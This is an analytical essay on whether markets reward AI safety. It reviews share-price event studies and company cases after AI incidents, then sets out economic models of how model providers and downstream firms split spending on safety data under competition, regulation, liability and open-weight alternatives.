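The entry model assumes that the public forgives a newcomer for failures it would not forgive in an incumbent. AI companies rarely publish how many customers they lose after a failure, so researchers mostly estimate the damage from share prices. That works only for companies listed on a stock exchange, so for most newcomers the evidence comes from individual cases.

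### How an event study works

An event study compares a company's share price after an event with the price it would probably have had otherwise. The researcher measures how the shares usually move with the market, often over about a year that ends before the event, then uses the market's movement at the time of the event to predict the shares' return. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. The total effect is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days, called the event window.

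Alphabet's shares fell by about 8%, a loss of $100 billion, when Bard's mistake became news. If the shares would have fallen 1% anyway because of the wider market, the abnormal return was −7%, and the news accounts for about $88 billion of the loss.

Shares also move for reasons unrelated to the event. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, measured abnormal returns at 1,830 American non-technology companies around the release of ChatGPT. The average over twelve trading days was −0.6%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a 3% fall at one company could easily be chance. With 120 independent events and the same variation, the average loss would have to be nearly 2% to be distinguishable from chance.

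A shorter window contains less unrelated news but can miss a slow reaction. Ceccarelli and Wang also compared companies by their ratings for managing environmental, social and governance risks. Over the first three days, companies rated one point higher had returns 0.23 percentage points higher on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. Over twelve days the difference was 0.80 percentage points, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

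The estimated loss also depends on the benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that news about one AI company can also move its industry and sometimes the whole market. Microsoft's shares rose 3% on the day Alphabet's fell. If a researcher predicted Alphabet's return from rivals that had risen by 3%, its estimated abnormal loss would be 11% instead of 7%. If the bad news had lowered the rivals' shares too, the same benchmark would have understated the loss.

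Even an accurate estimate includes more than lost business, because investors also allow for fines, compensation and repairs, and may pay less for shares that look riskier. Ceccarelli and Wang found signs of this last effect after ChatGPT's release. Shares in poorly rated companies did worse than others, and insurance against a large fall in their price became relatively more expensive, but analysts didn't lower their profit forecasts for these companies any more than for others. ChatGPT's release wasn't a safety failure, but the result shows that worry about AI can make a company less valuable before it loses any customers.

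### What AI failures do to share prices

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies' shares fell further than large ones', and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, then privacy, then fairness failures.

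Song and colleagues treat these losses as a cost of implementing AI, so their results describe companies that offer AI services, whether or not they built the models. This limits what the study can show about developers, which may have nothing else to sell. A shoe shop, by contrast, can switch off a chatbot that misleads customers and go on selling shoes.

Accuracy ranks high, which fits the repeat-purchase theory, since customers who get wrong answers have an obvious reason to leave. Accuracy also makes a model more useful, so a developer can improve it without an alignment tax. If the ranking holds for developers, the failures that investors punish most are ones developers already have other reasons to prevent. Fairness ranks last, perhaps because the victims are often not customers. For example, a hiring model that turns away qualified applicants harms those applicants, but the employer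 is the customer who pays for the model.

Later failures may have done more damage because AI had become more important to the companies, or because the public had become more alert to it. The trend may not have continued, because companies now disclose more of the risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. It also compares 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Companies failed to mention the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, in 68% of cases in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026.

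A company's share price can fall less after a scandal, even if the company loses just as much, when investors partly expected it. Suppose investors think a company has a 50% chance of a scandal that would reduce its value by 4%. Its shares will already be priced about 2% lower. If the scandal happens, the price falls by only another 2%, so an event study finds half the true cost.

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents at five American financial companies, much larger than the falls of 1–1.5% that Akey and colleagues found around data breaches. An average over five companies depends heavily on each of them. If one had lost 80%, the other four would have lost an average of only about 6%. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents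 had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without them. The incidents may have caused these problems, or struggling companies may have more incidents.

The 21% figure is a poor guide to the typical failure, if only because most incidents are too minor for investors to notice. *RealHarm* (2025) reviews failures of language-model applications and finds reputational damage to the organisation running the application in almost 90% of them. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the organisation often took the system offline, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016. The review is also a poor guide to the typical failure, because it covers only failures that somebody reported publicly. It counts bad publicity as a form of damage, and it can't show how many customers left.

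### Why small companies' shares fall further

Newcomers can have less money to lose despite Song and colleagues' result, which concerns percentages. A company worth $500 million that loses 3% of its value loses $15 million, while a company worth $500 billion that loses 0.5% loses $2.5 billion. The large company therefore has far more reason to buy a precaution, because that decision depends on the amount of money at stake.

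One likely reason for the difference is that a single AI product makes up more of a small company's business. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one misleading image in Google's search results may be too small, compared with Alphabet's revenue, for investors to care about. Amazon and Apple fit this explanation, since their filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk before only 8 of Amazon's 150 incidents and 12 of Apple's 72.

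News coverage could also produce the difference by itself. For example, large and small companies might each have 90 minor failures, which each cost 1% of a company's value, and 10 serious ones, which each cost 10%. If journalists report every failure at the large companies, the average reported failure there costs 1.9%. If they report all the serious failures at the small companies but only nine of the minor ones, the average there is 5.7%, even though equally serious failures cost both kinds of company the same percentage.

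Some evidence points the other way. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Rhee and Haunschild (2006), who found that highly reputed firms suffered larger market penalties per incident and called this the "liability of good reputation". Customers expect more of such a firm, so a failure surprises them more. But reputation is not the same as size, and a small laboratory known for its caution might suffer the same effect.

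A bigger limitation is that small listed companies differ from startups. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which doesn't file, had more incidents than any company that does, except Alphabet. Most newcomers in the entry model have no share price, so event studies can provide little evidence about them.

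### What six companies lost

The best-known cases differ in what the company lost and in whether customers or governments took it away:

| Company | What it lost | How long the loss lasted | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, after Bard's error in 2023 | $100 billion in market value | About three months | Product quality and fear of competition |
| Cruise, after a crash in 2023 | Its permits, then its funding | Permanent | Law, and regulators' loss of trust |
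| DeepSeek, 2025 | Government users and access to some app stores | Months in South Korea, longer elsewhere | Law and national security |
| xAI, after Grok's scandals of 2025–26 | Access to Indonesia and Malaysia | Weeks | Law |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Its independence and most of its value | Permanent | Lawsuits, among other causes |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | No visible loss of users | – | – |

Alphabet's share price was back above its earlier level by May 2023, helped by a rising market.

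Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a much more serious failure in October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. It later admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

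Without permits, Cruise couldn't carry passengers in California even if they still trusted it, so nobody can tell how many would have left by choice. The incomplete report probably hurt Cruise further, because a regulator that can't rely on a company's account has less reason to let it operate again. Cruise might also have closed without the crash, if GM had already begun to doubt that the business would make money.

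Other industries show how much a company's recovery depends on its customers' alternatives. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* compares Cruise with Boeing, whose 737 made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and Airbus's rival A320 family in 2018. After two crashes and the grounding of the 737 MAX, its share was 9% in 2020 and had recovered only to 31% by 2024. Airlines can't easily change supplier, since they order years ahead and train their pilots for particular aircraft. It is easier for doctors to prescribe a different drug. After a 2007 study linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart problems, its share of prescriptions for drugs of its type fell from 56% to 19% among Medicaid patients in the north-eastern United States. Most chatbot users could change product as easily as those doctors did, but a hospital that has built its software around one model would find it harder, as airlines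 do.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Security researchers soon found that one of its databases, which included users' chats, was open to anyone on the internet. Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, Australia banned the app from government devices, and South Korea halted new downloads for about two months. These governments were mainly worried about where users' data went. DeepSeek lost government users, but it had published R1's weights, so anyone who distrusted the app could run the model on their own computers.

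In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Around the following New Year, users had Grok produce sexualised images of real women and children. Many of the victims had never been xAI's customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks, and several other governments opened investigations. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists another report from that January that Grok produced images when users asked it to unredact photographs of women and children. The same month, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors had probably agreed most of the terms before the scandal, but they still went ahead.

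Character.AI, which offered chatbots that play characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of its former valuation, subject to court approval. According to the company's auction announcement, the service will keep running, but the accounts and data of users under 18 won't pass to the buyer.

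Factors other than the lawsuits may also have lowered Character.AI's value. Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in 2024, so the company on sale in 2026 was different from the one investors had valued at $1 billion. Character.AI also lost business when it stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025. The company made that decision under legal and public pressure, and the minors may have been happy to stay.

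OpenAI faces similar accusations and has kept growing. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. By then, families had sued over suicides, and Florida had sued over the company's claims about safety. Eight more states sued in October 2026, too late to affect the September figure.

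Growth of about 50% shows that the accusations didn't drive most users away, but OpenAI could still have lost many. If it would otherwise have reached 1.25 billion users, it lost 50 million because of the accusations, and no published figure would show this. Most of these users also pay nothing, and a company can keep gaining them while businesses that were about to sign contracts choose another supplier.

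### Harm to people who aren't customers

The cases suggest that when AI companies harm outsiders, governments and courts penalize them more than customers do by leaving. Studies of other industries suggest a similar pattern.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as their legal penalties. If a company loses $50 million in value and expects to pay $50 million in fines and clean-up costs, investors don't expect its customers to leave. Customers may stay because the pollution harms other people, such as those who live downstream of a factory and have never bought anything from it.

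This fits Armour, Mayer and Polo's (2017) British research on financial penalties, which found no reputational losses after harm to third parties. The two studies cover very different offences, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to banks or polluters. Neither study covers AI, and an AI company depends more than a chemical plant does on the public, who might sympathise with a victim.

Company filings give some indirect evidence about AI. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, filings covered the relevant risk in 67% of incidents where a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, compared with 2% of incidents involving harm to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media.

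In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had already described. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk that the filings didn't mention before or afterwards. The student was a user, while the news sites depended on Google but couldn't take much business away from it.

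A company may leave a risk out of its filings even when that risk costs it money, so an omission doesn't prove that an incident cost the company little. But the figures for fraud suggest that it matters who the victim is. Companies left the relevant risk out of their filings in 42% of fraud incidents, a higher share than for any other type of risk in the best-covered group. When criminals run scam advertisements with faked celebrities on Facebook, the people they cheat bear most of the loss, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

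Legal pressure can make it expensive for a company to harm people who aren't its customers. The pedestrian in San Francisco wasn't Cruise's passenger, yet Cruise lost its permits. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues note that both companies acted under pressure from regulators, courts or the press. When the victims aren't customers, the threat of lost business adds little to the threat of legal consequences, unless a scandal is bad enough to upset customers on the victims' behalf.

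### Does anyone treat newcomers more leniently?

A safety failure can hurt a newcomer less if fewer people notice it or if those who do notice punish the company less. The newcomer still has to survive whatever punishment it receives. There is evidence that newcomers' failures attract less notice, but little evidence that people punish newcomers less or that newcomers survive punishment more easily.

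Large companies appear in the records far more often than small ones. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. In Ceccarelli and Wang's data on cyberattacks and data breaches, a company with ten times the assets of another was about 6 percentage points more likely to have at least one recorded incident in 2023–24. Large companies have more users and more systems that can fail, so part of the difference must reflect more actual failures, and the rest may arise because their failures get more attention.

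Incident databases can't show whether a company has had few failures or has had failures that few people noticed. Atherton, who edits one of these databases, warns that clusters of incidents partly reflect what its staff chose to research. For example, Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched local news for earlier cases that were already public but had received little or no attention abroad. A newcomer's failures can also be public but known to only a few people, none of them customers it hopes to win.

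Companies seldom report AI incidents themselves. According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational risk from AI in their filings, but the companies in Allmendinger and colleagues' study reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. A failure at a company that no journalist follows is therefore likely to stay unknown. This is the strongest argument for giving the newcomer in the entry model a looser safety constraint.

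Public attention can hurt a company's performance even without a safety failure. In *Does Greater Public Scrutiny Hurt a Firm's Performance?*, Bennett, Stulz and Wang study companies that join the S&P 500, which brings them more public attention, and find that greater scrutiny goes with worse performance. This supports the idea that large companies are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that they respond by making safer products.

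People who do notice a newcomer's failure seem no more forgiving than they are of a large company's. Small listed companies lose a larger share of their value, and families sued Character.AI even though it was small. Alphabet could absorb a $100 million lawsuit that would put most startups out of business.

A newcomer can lose a larger share of its value per failure than an incumbent, even if the public notices fewer of its failures. Suppose a newcomer is worth $100 million, the public notices one in ten of its failures, and each noticed failure costs it 30% of its value. An incumbent is worth $100 billion, the public notices eight in ten of its failures, and each noticed failure costs it 1%. The average failure, noticed or not, then costs the newcomer $3 million, or 3% of its value, and the incumbent $800 million, or 0.8%.

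In the entry model, any reputational damage is fatal, so the model accounts for a newcomer's lower chance of being noticed but not its greater fragility. A careless newcomer wins the market in the model, but in reality some would win users and others would fail at the first serious scandal. Counting only the survivors would make carelessness look safer than it is.

The timing of a failure also matters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates six AI companies over 40 months, with a language model making each company's decisions. In five of the runs, the company modelled on OpenAI had its first critical incident in month 7, before it had built up a large market share, and it ended with 7% to 44% of the market. When its first critical incident came in month 20 or later, it ended with 32% to 73%, much the same as in runs without a critical incident.

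The simulation is weak evidence, because the five early failures all come from a single sequence of incidents. It is interesting mainly because its rules favour small companies, which have fewer incidents and lose slightly less user satisfaction from each one than a dominant company would. Even so, the early failure did lasting damage, because it left the company with less revenue and investment to improve its next model.

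A newcomer that succeeds may soon attract attention. DeepSeek was less than two years old and little known outside the industry when it released R1. Italy's order came ten days later.

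## How much safety do model providers and the firms that use their models pay for?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly said passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

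The tribunal didn't say who built the chatbot. If Air Canada had bought it from an AI company, the tribunal would still have ordered only the airline to pay, and most passengers would never have learned the supplier's name.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* examines why a provider in that position might still pay for safety. Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one provider's language model. When a customer asks about cancelling a booking, a chatbot might give legal advice it isn't qualified to give, and the agency would lose business or pay a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, but the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model.

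### Four stages and a cost formula

The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, such as examples of good answers to risky questions.
2. The provider bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety data to collect for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how many bookings to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy them all.

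Everyone knows what happened in earlier stages and can predict the later ones. When the provider collects data, for example, it already knows how the agencies will respond.

An agency's cost per booking is

a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot. The first part, a, is what a booking would cost if the model were perfectly trained. It includes accidents that no amount of data would prevent. The second part is the expected safety loss that data can reduce. It equals b at the starting level, where n is 1, and β gives the speed at which it falls.

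Tsoy gives formulas without numbers, so the amounts below are illustrative. Suppose b is $1 and β is 0.34, the exponent from the entry model. With 100 examples, the expected loss per booking falls from $1 to 21 cents. Another 9,900 examples reduce it by only 17 cents.

The formula comes from scaling laws for AI models in general, and there is some indirect evidence that safety follows the same kind of curve. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained small classifiers on between 32 and a million labelled examples to monitor 20 language models by reading their internal activity. The classifiers' errors fell towards a floor as the number of examples increased, and fell faster when the language model was larger. But these classifiers monitor a model without changing it, so safety training could follow a different curve.

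Unlike in the entry model, safety doesn't make the chatbot less useful in this model. Tsoy assumes that *a* already reflects the best balance between safety and usefulness, and that more data only helps a company get closer to that balance.

### How much data an agency collects

Suppose three agencies serve a market of a million customers. Their substitutability, which Tsoy writes as γ, is 0.8 on a scale from 0 (customers see no connection between the agencies' services) to 1 (customers see no difference). If nobody would pay more than $100 for a booking and each booking costs the agency $28, the model predicts that each agency sells 200,000 bookings at $48 and makes a profit of $4 million.

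If one agency cuts its cost per booking by $1, its profit rises by about $259,000. It saves $200,000 on the bookings it already sells. It gains the other $59,000 because its rivals expect it to sell more and so sell less themselves, which helps keep up the price it receives. Tsoy uses A for this sensitivity of profit to cost.

The agency therefore wants to make the sum of two costs as small as possible:

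A × b/k^β + λk

where k is its number of examples and λ is the price of each. (The provider's data come in later.) One more example reduces the first cost by βbA/k^(1+β) and raises the second by λ. The agency stops collecting when these are equal, which gives

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

At $10 per example, each agency collects about 880 examples for $8,800. Its expected safety loss is then 10 cents per booking.

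If b doubles to $2, perhaps because customers have become less forgiving, the agency collects 68% more data, or 1,475 examples. The extra data prevents only 16% of the remaining avoidable accidents.

Size has the same effect. In an appendix where Tsoy allows the firms to differ, an agency with twice the bookings of its rival but the same b collects 68% more data. It spends more in total but less per booking.

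### Why competing agencies buy more safety than suits the industry

An agency that becomes safer and cheaper takes business from its rivals. When one of the three cuts its cost by $1 per booking, the gains and losses are:

| Who is affected | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The agency itself | +$259,000 |
| Its two rivals together | −$148,000 |
| The industry as a whole | +$111,000 |
| Customers, through lower prices and more bookings | +$144,000 |

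The agency counts the full $259,000 when it decides how much data to buy. That is 2.33 times the $111,000 that an industry trying to maximise its total profit would count, so each agency buys 880 examples instead of 470. The extra data lowers the expected loss from 12 cents per booking to 10.

This is too much safety only when judged by the companies' profits. Tsoy also measures market welfare, which adds the customers' gain to industry profit. The total is about $256,000, very close to what the agency counts for itself, so the agencies collect only about 1% more data than would maximise market welfare. If their services were less alike, with a substitutability of 0.3, they would collect 19% too little. Competition never pushes two agencies past the market-welfare optimum, but it pushes three past it when substitutability is above 0.78, and six when it is above 0.54.

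More competitors nevertheless mean less safety data for each chatbot. If three more agencies enter, each of the six sells 120,000 bookings instead of 200,000, so a safer chatbot saves it less money. Each agency then collects about 650 examples, 26% fewer. The amount that would maximise industry profit falls even faster, to about 220, so each agency now collects about three times that amount, even though its chatbot is less safe than when there were three agencies.

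As the agencies' services become more alike, safety investment (A) first falls and then rises. With three agencies, A falls by 28% as substitutability goes from 0 to about 0.73, because closer competition reduces their sales. Beyond that point, the chance to take business from rivals matters more, but A recovers by only about 4%.

Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, had already found these patterns for ordinary products whose makers must compensate anyone they injure. In their model, too, each firm always puts less effort into safety as the number of firms grows. Firms selling close substitutes put more effort into safety than is best for society, because they gain from taking customers from rivals ("business-stealing") and society doesn't.

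Competition looks worse for safety in *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua, 2015), which models reputation directly. When products become more alike, prices fall, and a firm earns less from keeping its good name. Tsoy's formula leaves this out because b stays the same however little an agency earns on each booking. An agency that loses a customer loses $20 of profit per booking when there are three agencies, but only $12 when there are six. If b shrank in proportion, from $1 to 60 cents, each of the six agencies would collect about 445 examples, half as many as when there were three. Tsoy's results on competition therefore apply better to fines and compensation than to lost business.

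### Why the provider invests at all

The provider earns money from safety through the fee. In the bargaining stage, the provider and each agency divide what the chatbot is worth to that agency:

value of the chatbot = savings on running the business − remaining safety losses − the agency's own spending on safety

Suppose the chatbot would cut an agency's cost from $30 to $28 per booking if safety were perfect. That saving is worth $519,000 to the agency. Subtracting $26,000 for safety losses and $9,000 for the agency's data leaves about $484,000. If the provider and the agency have equal bargaining power, the provider gets half of this on top of its running costs. So for each dollar by which the provider reduces the agency's safety losses, the provider's fee rises by 50 cents.

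The provider has one advantage over the agencies, which is that all of them can use its data. But its data are less relevant to travel. Tsoy assumes that n of the provider's examples do as much good as n^ρ of an agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The value of ρ has a large effect on who does the work. If the provider can generate examples for 10 cents each, the results are:

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
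|---|---|---|
| Examples the provider collects | 5,600 | 54,000 |
| Their worth to each agency, in examples of its own | 75 | 6,200 |
| Examples each agency adds | 805 | 0 |
| Expected safety loss per booking | 10 cents | 5 cents |

When ρ is 0.5, the provider's work lowers the industry's spending on safety but doesn't make the chatbots any safer. Each agency wants 880 examples behind its chatbot, so if the provider supplies the equivalent of 75, each agency collects 75 fewer itself. The provider spends $560, which saves the three agencies about $2,200 in total, and it receives half of that saving in fees.

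When ρ is 0.8, the provider's data are so useful that it collects far more than any agency would pay for alone. The agencies stop collecting data, and the expected loss falls by half. A provider therefore contributes most to safety when its customers face similar problems, such as offensive language, and least when the risks are specific to one business, such as misstating the rules for cancelling a flight.

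With ρ at 0.5, the provider also invests less than would be best for the industry itself. If it collected 22,500 examples instead of 5,600, it would spend another $1,690 and save the agencies another $2,250. But it would receive only half of that saving, $1,125, so it doesn't collect the extra examples. The agencies would be better off if they all shared the cost, but each negotiates its own fee, and none has a reason to pay for data that its rivals will use too.

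The provider can invest more than would maximise industry profit. When ρ is 0.8, it collects 13% more than that amount, because each agency pays partly to avoid being the only one without a good chatbot. It still collects about 40% less than would maximise market welfare, because customers' gains don't affect the negotiation.

The type of fee also affects how much the provider invests in safety. Under a flat subscription, the agency pays a fixed sum plus the cost of running the model. If the provider instead takes its profit as a charge on every token, the agency's cost per booking rises. A charge of $1 per booking reduces the agency's profit by $259,000 but brings the provider only $200,000. The provider gains less from a safer model under a per-token charge, and with ρ at 0.5 it collects 3,300 examples instead of the 5,600 under a flat subscription.

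All this assumes that an agency's training adds to the provider's, but it may instead undo it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which further training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. An agency that trained its chatbot on ordinary booking conversations might undo much of the safety work it had paid the provider for. Filters for harmful text wouldn't catch the problem, because the conversations contain none. The agency would then need to spend money just to restore the safety the provider had supplied.

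### Standards, audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. None of the policies in the paper's main analysis then reduces safety, but some leave it unchanged. With ρ at 0.5, their effects are:

| Policy | Examples behind each chatbot | Avoidable accidents per booking | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | – | – |
| The provider must collect 22,500 examples | 880 | No change | Rises |
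| Each chatbot must have the equivalent of 2,000 examples | 2,000 | 24% fewer | Falls |
| Fines double b | 1,475 | 16% fewer | Falls |
| A subsidy halves the agencies' cost of data | 1,475 | 16% fewer | Rises |
| A subsidy halves the provider's cost of data | 880 | No change | Rises |

A regulator that audits only the provider could easily think it had improved safety when it hadn't, because the provider would have four times as much data but each agency would respond by collecting less. To make the chatbots safer, the regulator would have to demand more than 770,000 examples from the provider, enough that the agencies would collect none. If ρ were 0.8, the provider would already be collecting all the data, and any requirement above its current level would improve safety.

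A minimum standard for the finished chatbots is more reliable. The agencies have to meet it if they fall short, and it has no effect if they already exceed it. It also never leads the provider to invest less. But a very strict standard could make the agencies give up on AI. In the example, this happens when meeting the standard takes about 51,000 examples of data, which would cost as much as the chatbot saves. Even with that much data, 58 times what the agencies would choose for themselves, a quarter of the avoidable accidents would remain.

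Fines for accidents and subsidies for the agencies' data affect safety equally in the example, because doubling b and halving λ have the same effect on k. But fines come out of the companies' profits and might make them slower to adopt AI, while subsidies come from public money. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the companies. The tax would in effect make the agencies contribute to the shared data that none of them will buy alone.

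### Making the provider liable

A law that makes the provider pay for accidents may make it more careful. In Tsoy's appendix on liability, this depends on whether the law creates a new liability or only moves an existing one.

Suppose a court rules that the provider must bear half of the $1 loss per booking that the agencies used to bear alone. The provider raises its fee to cover this. The provider and the agency together still lose $1 per booking, so they invest as much as before and make the same profits.

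A new liability adds to the total and usually increases safety investment, but it can reduce investment if data would prevent hardly any of the accidents it covers. For example, a new liability of $1.50 per booking for unavoidable accidents and 1 cent for avoidable ones would make the chatbot less profitable, reduce bookings and lower safety investment by just under 1%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a different view of who should be liable. Drawing on the economics of accident law, it argues that if several parties could each reduce a harm, any of them that faces no liability will invest too little. The two views rest on different assumptions about contracts. In his appendix, Tsoy assumes the provider and the agency bargain over the agency's safety work as well as the fee, so either can pay the other to be careful. In practice, a provider may not know how an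 agency trains its chatbot, and the agency can't easily check how much safety data the provider collected. It then matters much more whom the law holds liable. A contract between the two companies also doesn't compensate the person the chatbot harmed.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an earlier model of a provider and a downstream firm, in which a weak safety rule can do harm. In the model, the two companies first agree how to share the revenue, which grows with the product's final level of safety. The provider then brings the product to some level of safety, and the downstream firm can raise it further.

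In their simplest example, revenue equals the safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the downstream firm raises it to 0.5. The provider earns 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm, but not the provider, to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the product's current 0.5. The provider can then do no safety work, because the downstream firm must reach 0.49 regardless. The downstream firm has to pay for all of it, which costs 0.24 and uses up almost all of its 0.245 in revenue. The provider also earns 0.245 but has no costs, so it is better off than before, and the product is slightly less safe.

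Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety when the companies split revenue equally, and a minimum just above 0.375 reduces it most, by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum reduces safety. In their own version of the example, the companies can renegotiate after the rule is announced. The provider then adds 0.245 and takes 88% of the revenue, the downstream firm makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49.

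Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the downstream firm 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A promise between the companies wouldn't achieve this, because the downstream firm would gain by doing less once the provider had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

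Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. How the provider is paid seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider gets a share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the downstream firm's costs rise. In Tsoy's model, it gets a share of what the chatbot is worth after the agency has paid for safety. Leaving more work to the agency lowers the provider's own fee, so a weak rule gives it no reason to do less. Laufer and colleagues' result would disappear if their provider were paid this way, even if their simplified costs stayed the same.

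Real contracts may fit neither model. Many providers charge everyone the same published price per token, which a small travel agency can't negotiate. The provider then gains from safety only if a safer model brings in more customers or more use. It also has little reason to care how much an agency spends on meeting a safety rule, and that is the condition under which such a rule backfires. A regulator that isn't sure how providers are paid would be safer setting standards for both companies, or setting the downstream standard well above what firms already achieve.

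### Newcomers and open-weight models

So far the agencies have had only one provider to choose from. If another could enter the market, the first provider would have to charge much less, but it wouldn't necessarily invest less in safety.

Suppose a newcomer offers an agency an equally good model with the same 5,600 safety examples, and charges only its running costs plus the $560 cost of the examples. The agency now has an alternative, so it bargains with the first provider over $560 instead of $484,000. With equal bargaining power, each agency pays the first provider $280 above running costs. The provider collects $840 from the three agencies, spends $560 on data and keeps $280, compared with about $726,000 when it had no competition.

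The provider still collects 5,600 examples, because each one saves the agencies as much as before and the provider still gets half of the saving. Its remaining profit comes from spreading the cost of the data over three customers, while the newcomer would have only one. With two agencies and equal bargaining power, this profit would be zero. The result therefore depends on the provider having enough customers and being willing to stay in business for very little profit.

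A careless newcomer does worse here than in the entry model, where users don't mind if its product is unsafe. If it collected no safety data, it would save $560, but the agency would have to collect 75 more examples for $750. The newcomer would have to lower its price by $750 to win the agency's business. Carelessness therefore costs a newcomer money when its business customers expect to be blamed for accidents and can tell how safe its model is.

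Free open-weight models also reduce the provider's fees without changing what it invests, as long as the agencies keep using its model. If they switch to an open model, they lose the provider's safety data. With ρ at 0.5, they make up the difference themselves and end up with 880 examples as before. With ρ at 0.8, they drop from the equivalent of 6,200 examples to 880, and the expected safety loss doubles from 5 to 10 cents per booking. This assumes the open model comes with no extra safety training.

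Tsoy assumes that open-weight models exist. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, instead let the provider choose how open to be. An open model earns the provider a better reputation but less in fees. A provider with a weak model may open it partly so that other firms can improve it, while one with a strong model tends to keep it closed and charge for it. The open models available to agencies are therefore likely to be worse than the best closed ones, which limits how far they can push fees down.

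### Losses the model leaves out

Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts what customers gain from cheaper bookings but not what they suffer in accidents. Moffatt got most of the money back, but many people wouldn't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. An appendix adds the harm to customers, which can reverse the conclusion that the agencies' 880 examples for each chatbot are slightly too many. If avoidable accidents cost customers as much, after any compensation, as they cost the agencies, the best amount of data rises from 870 examples to about 1,340, and 880 is about a third too few.

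Harm that data can't prevent has the opposite effect in the formula. A safer chatbot makes bookings cheaper, so the agencies sell more of them, and some of the extra customers have accidents that no training would have prevented. If these accidents were serious enough, fewer bookings would be better, even if that meant a less safe chatbot. A regulator could address this more directly by limiting what the chatbot is used for.

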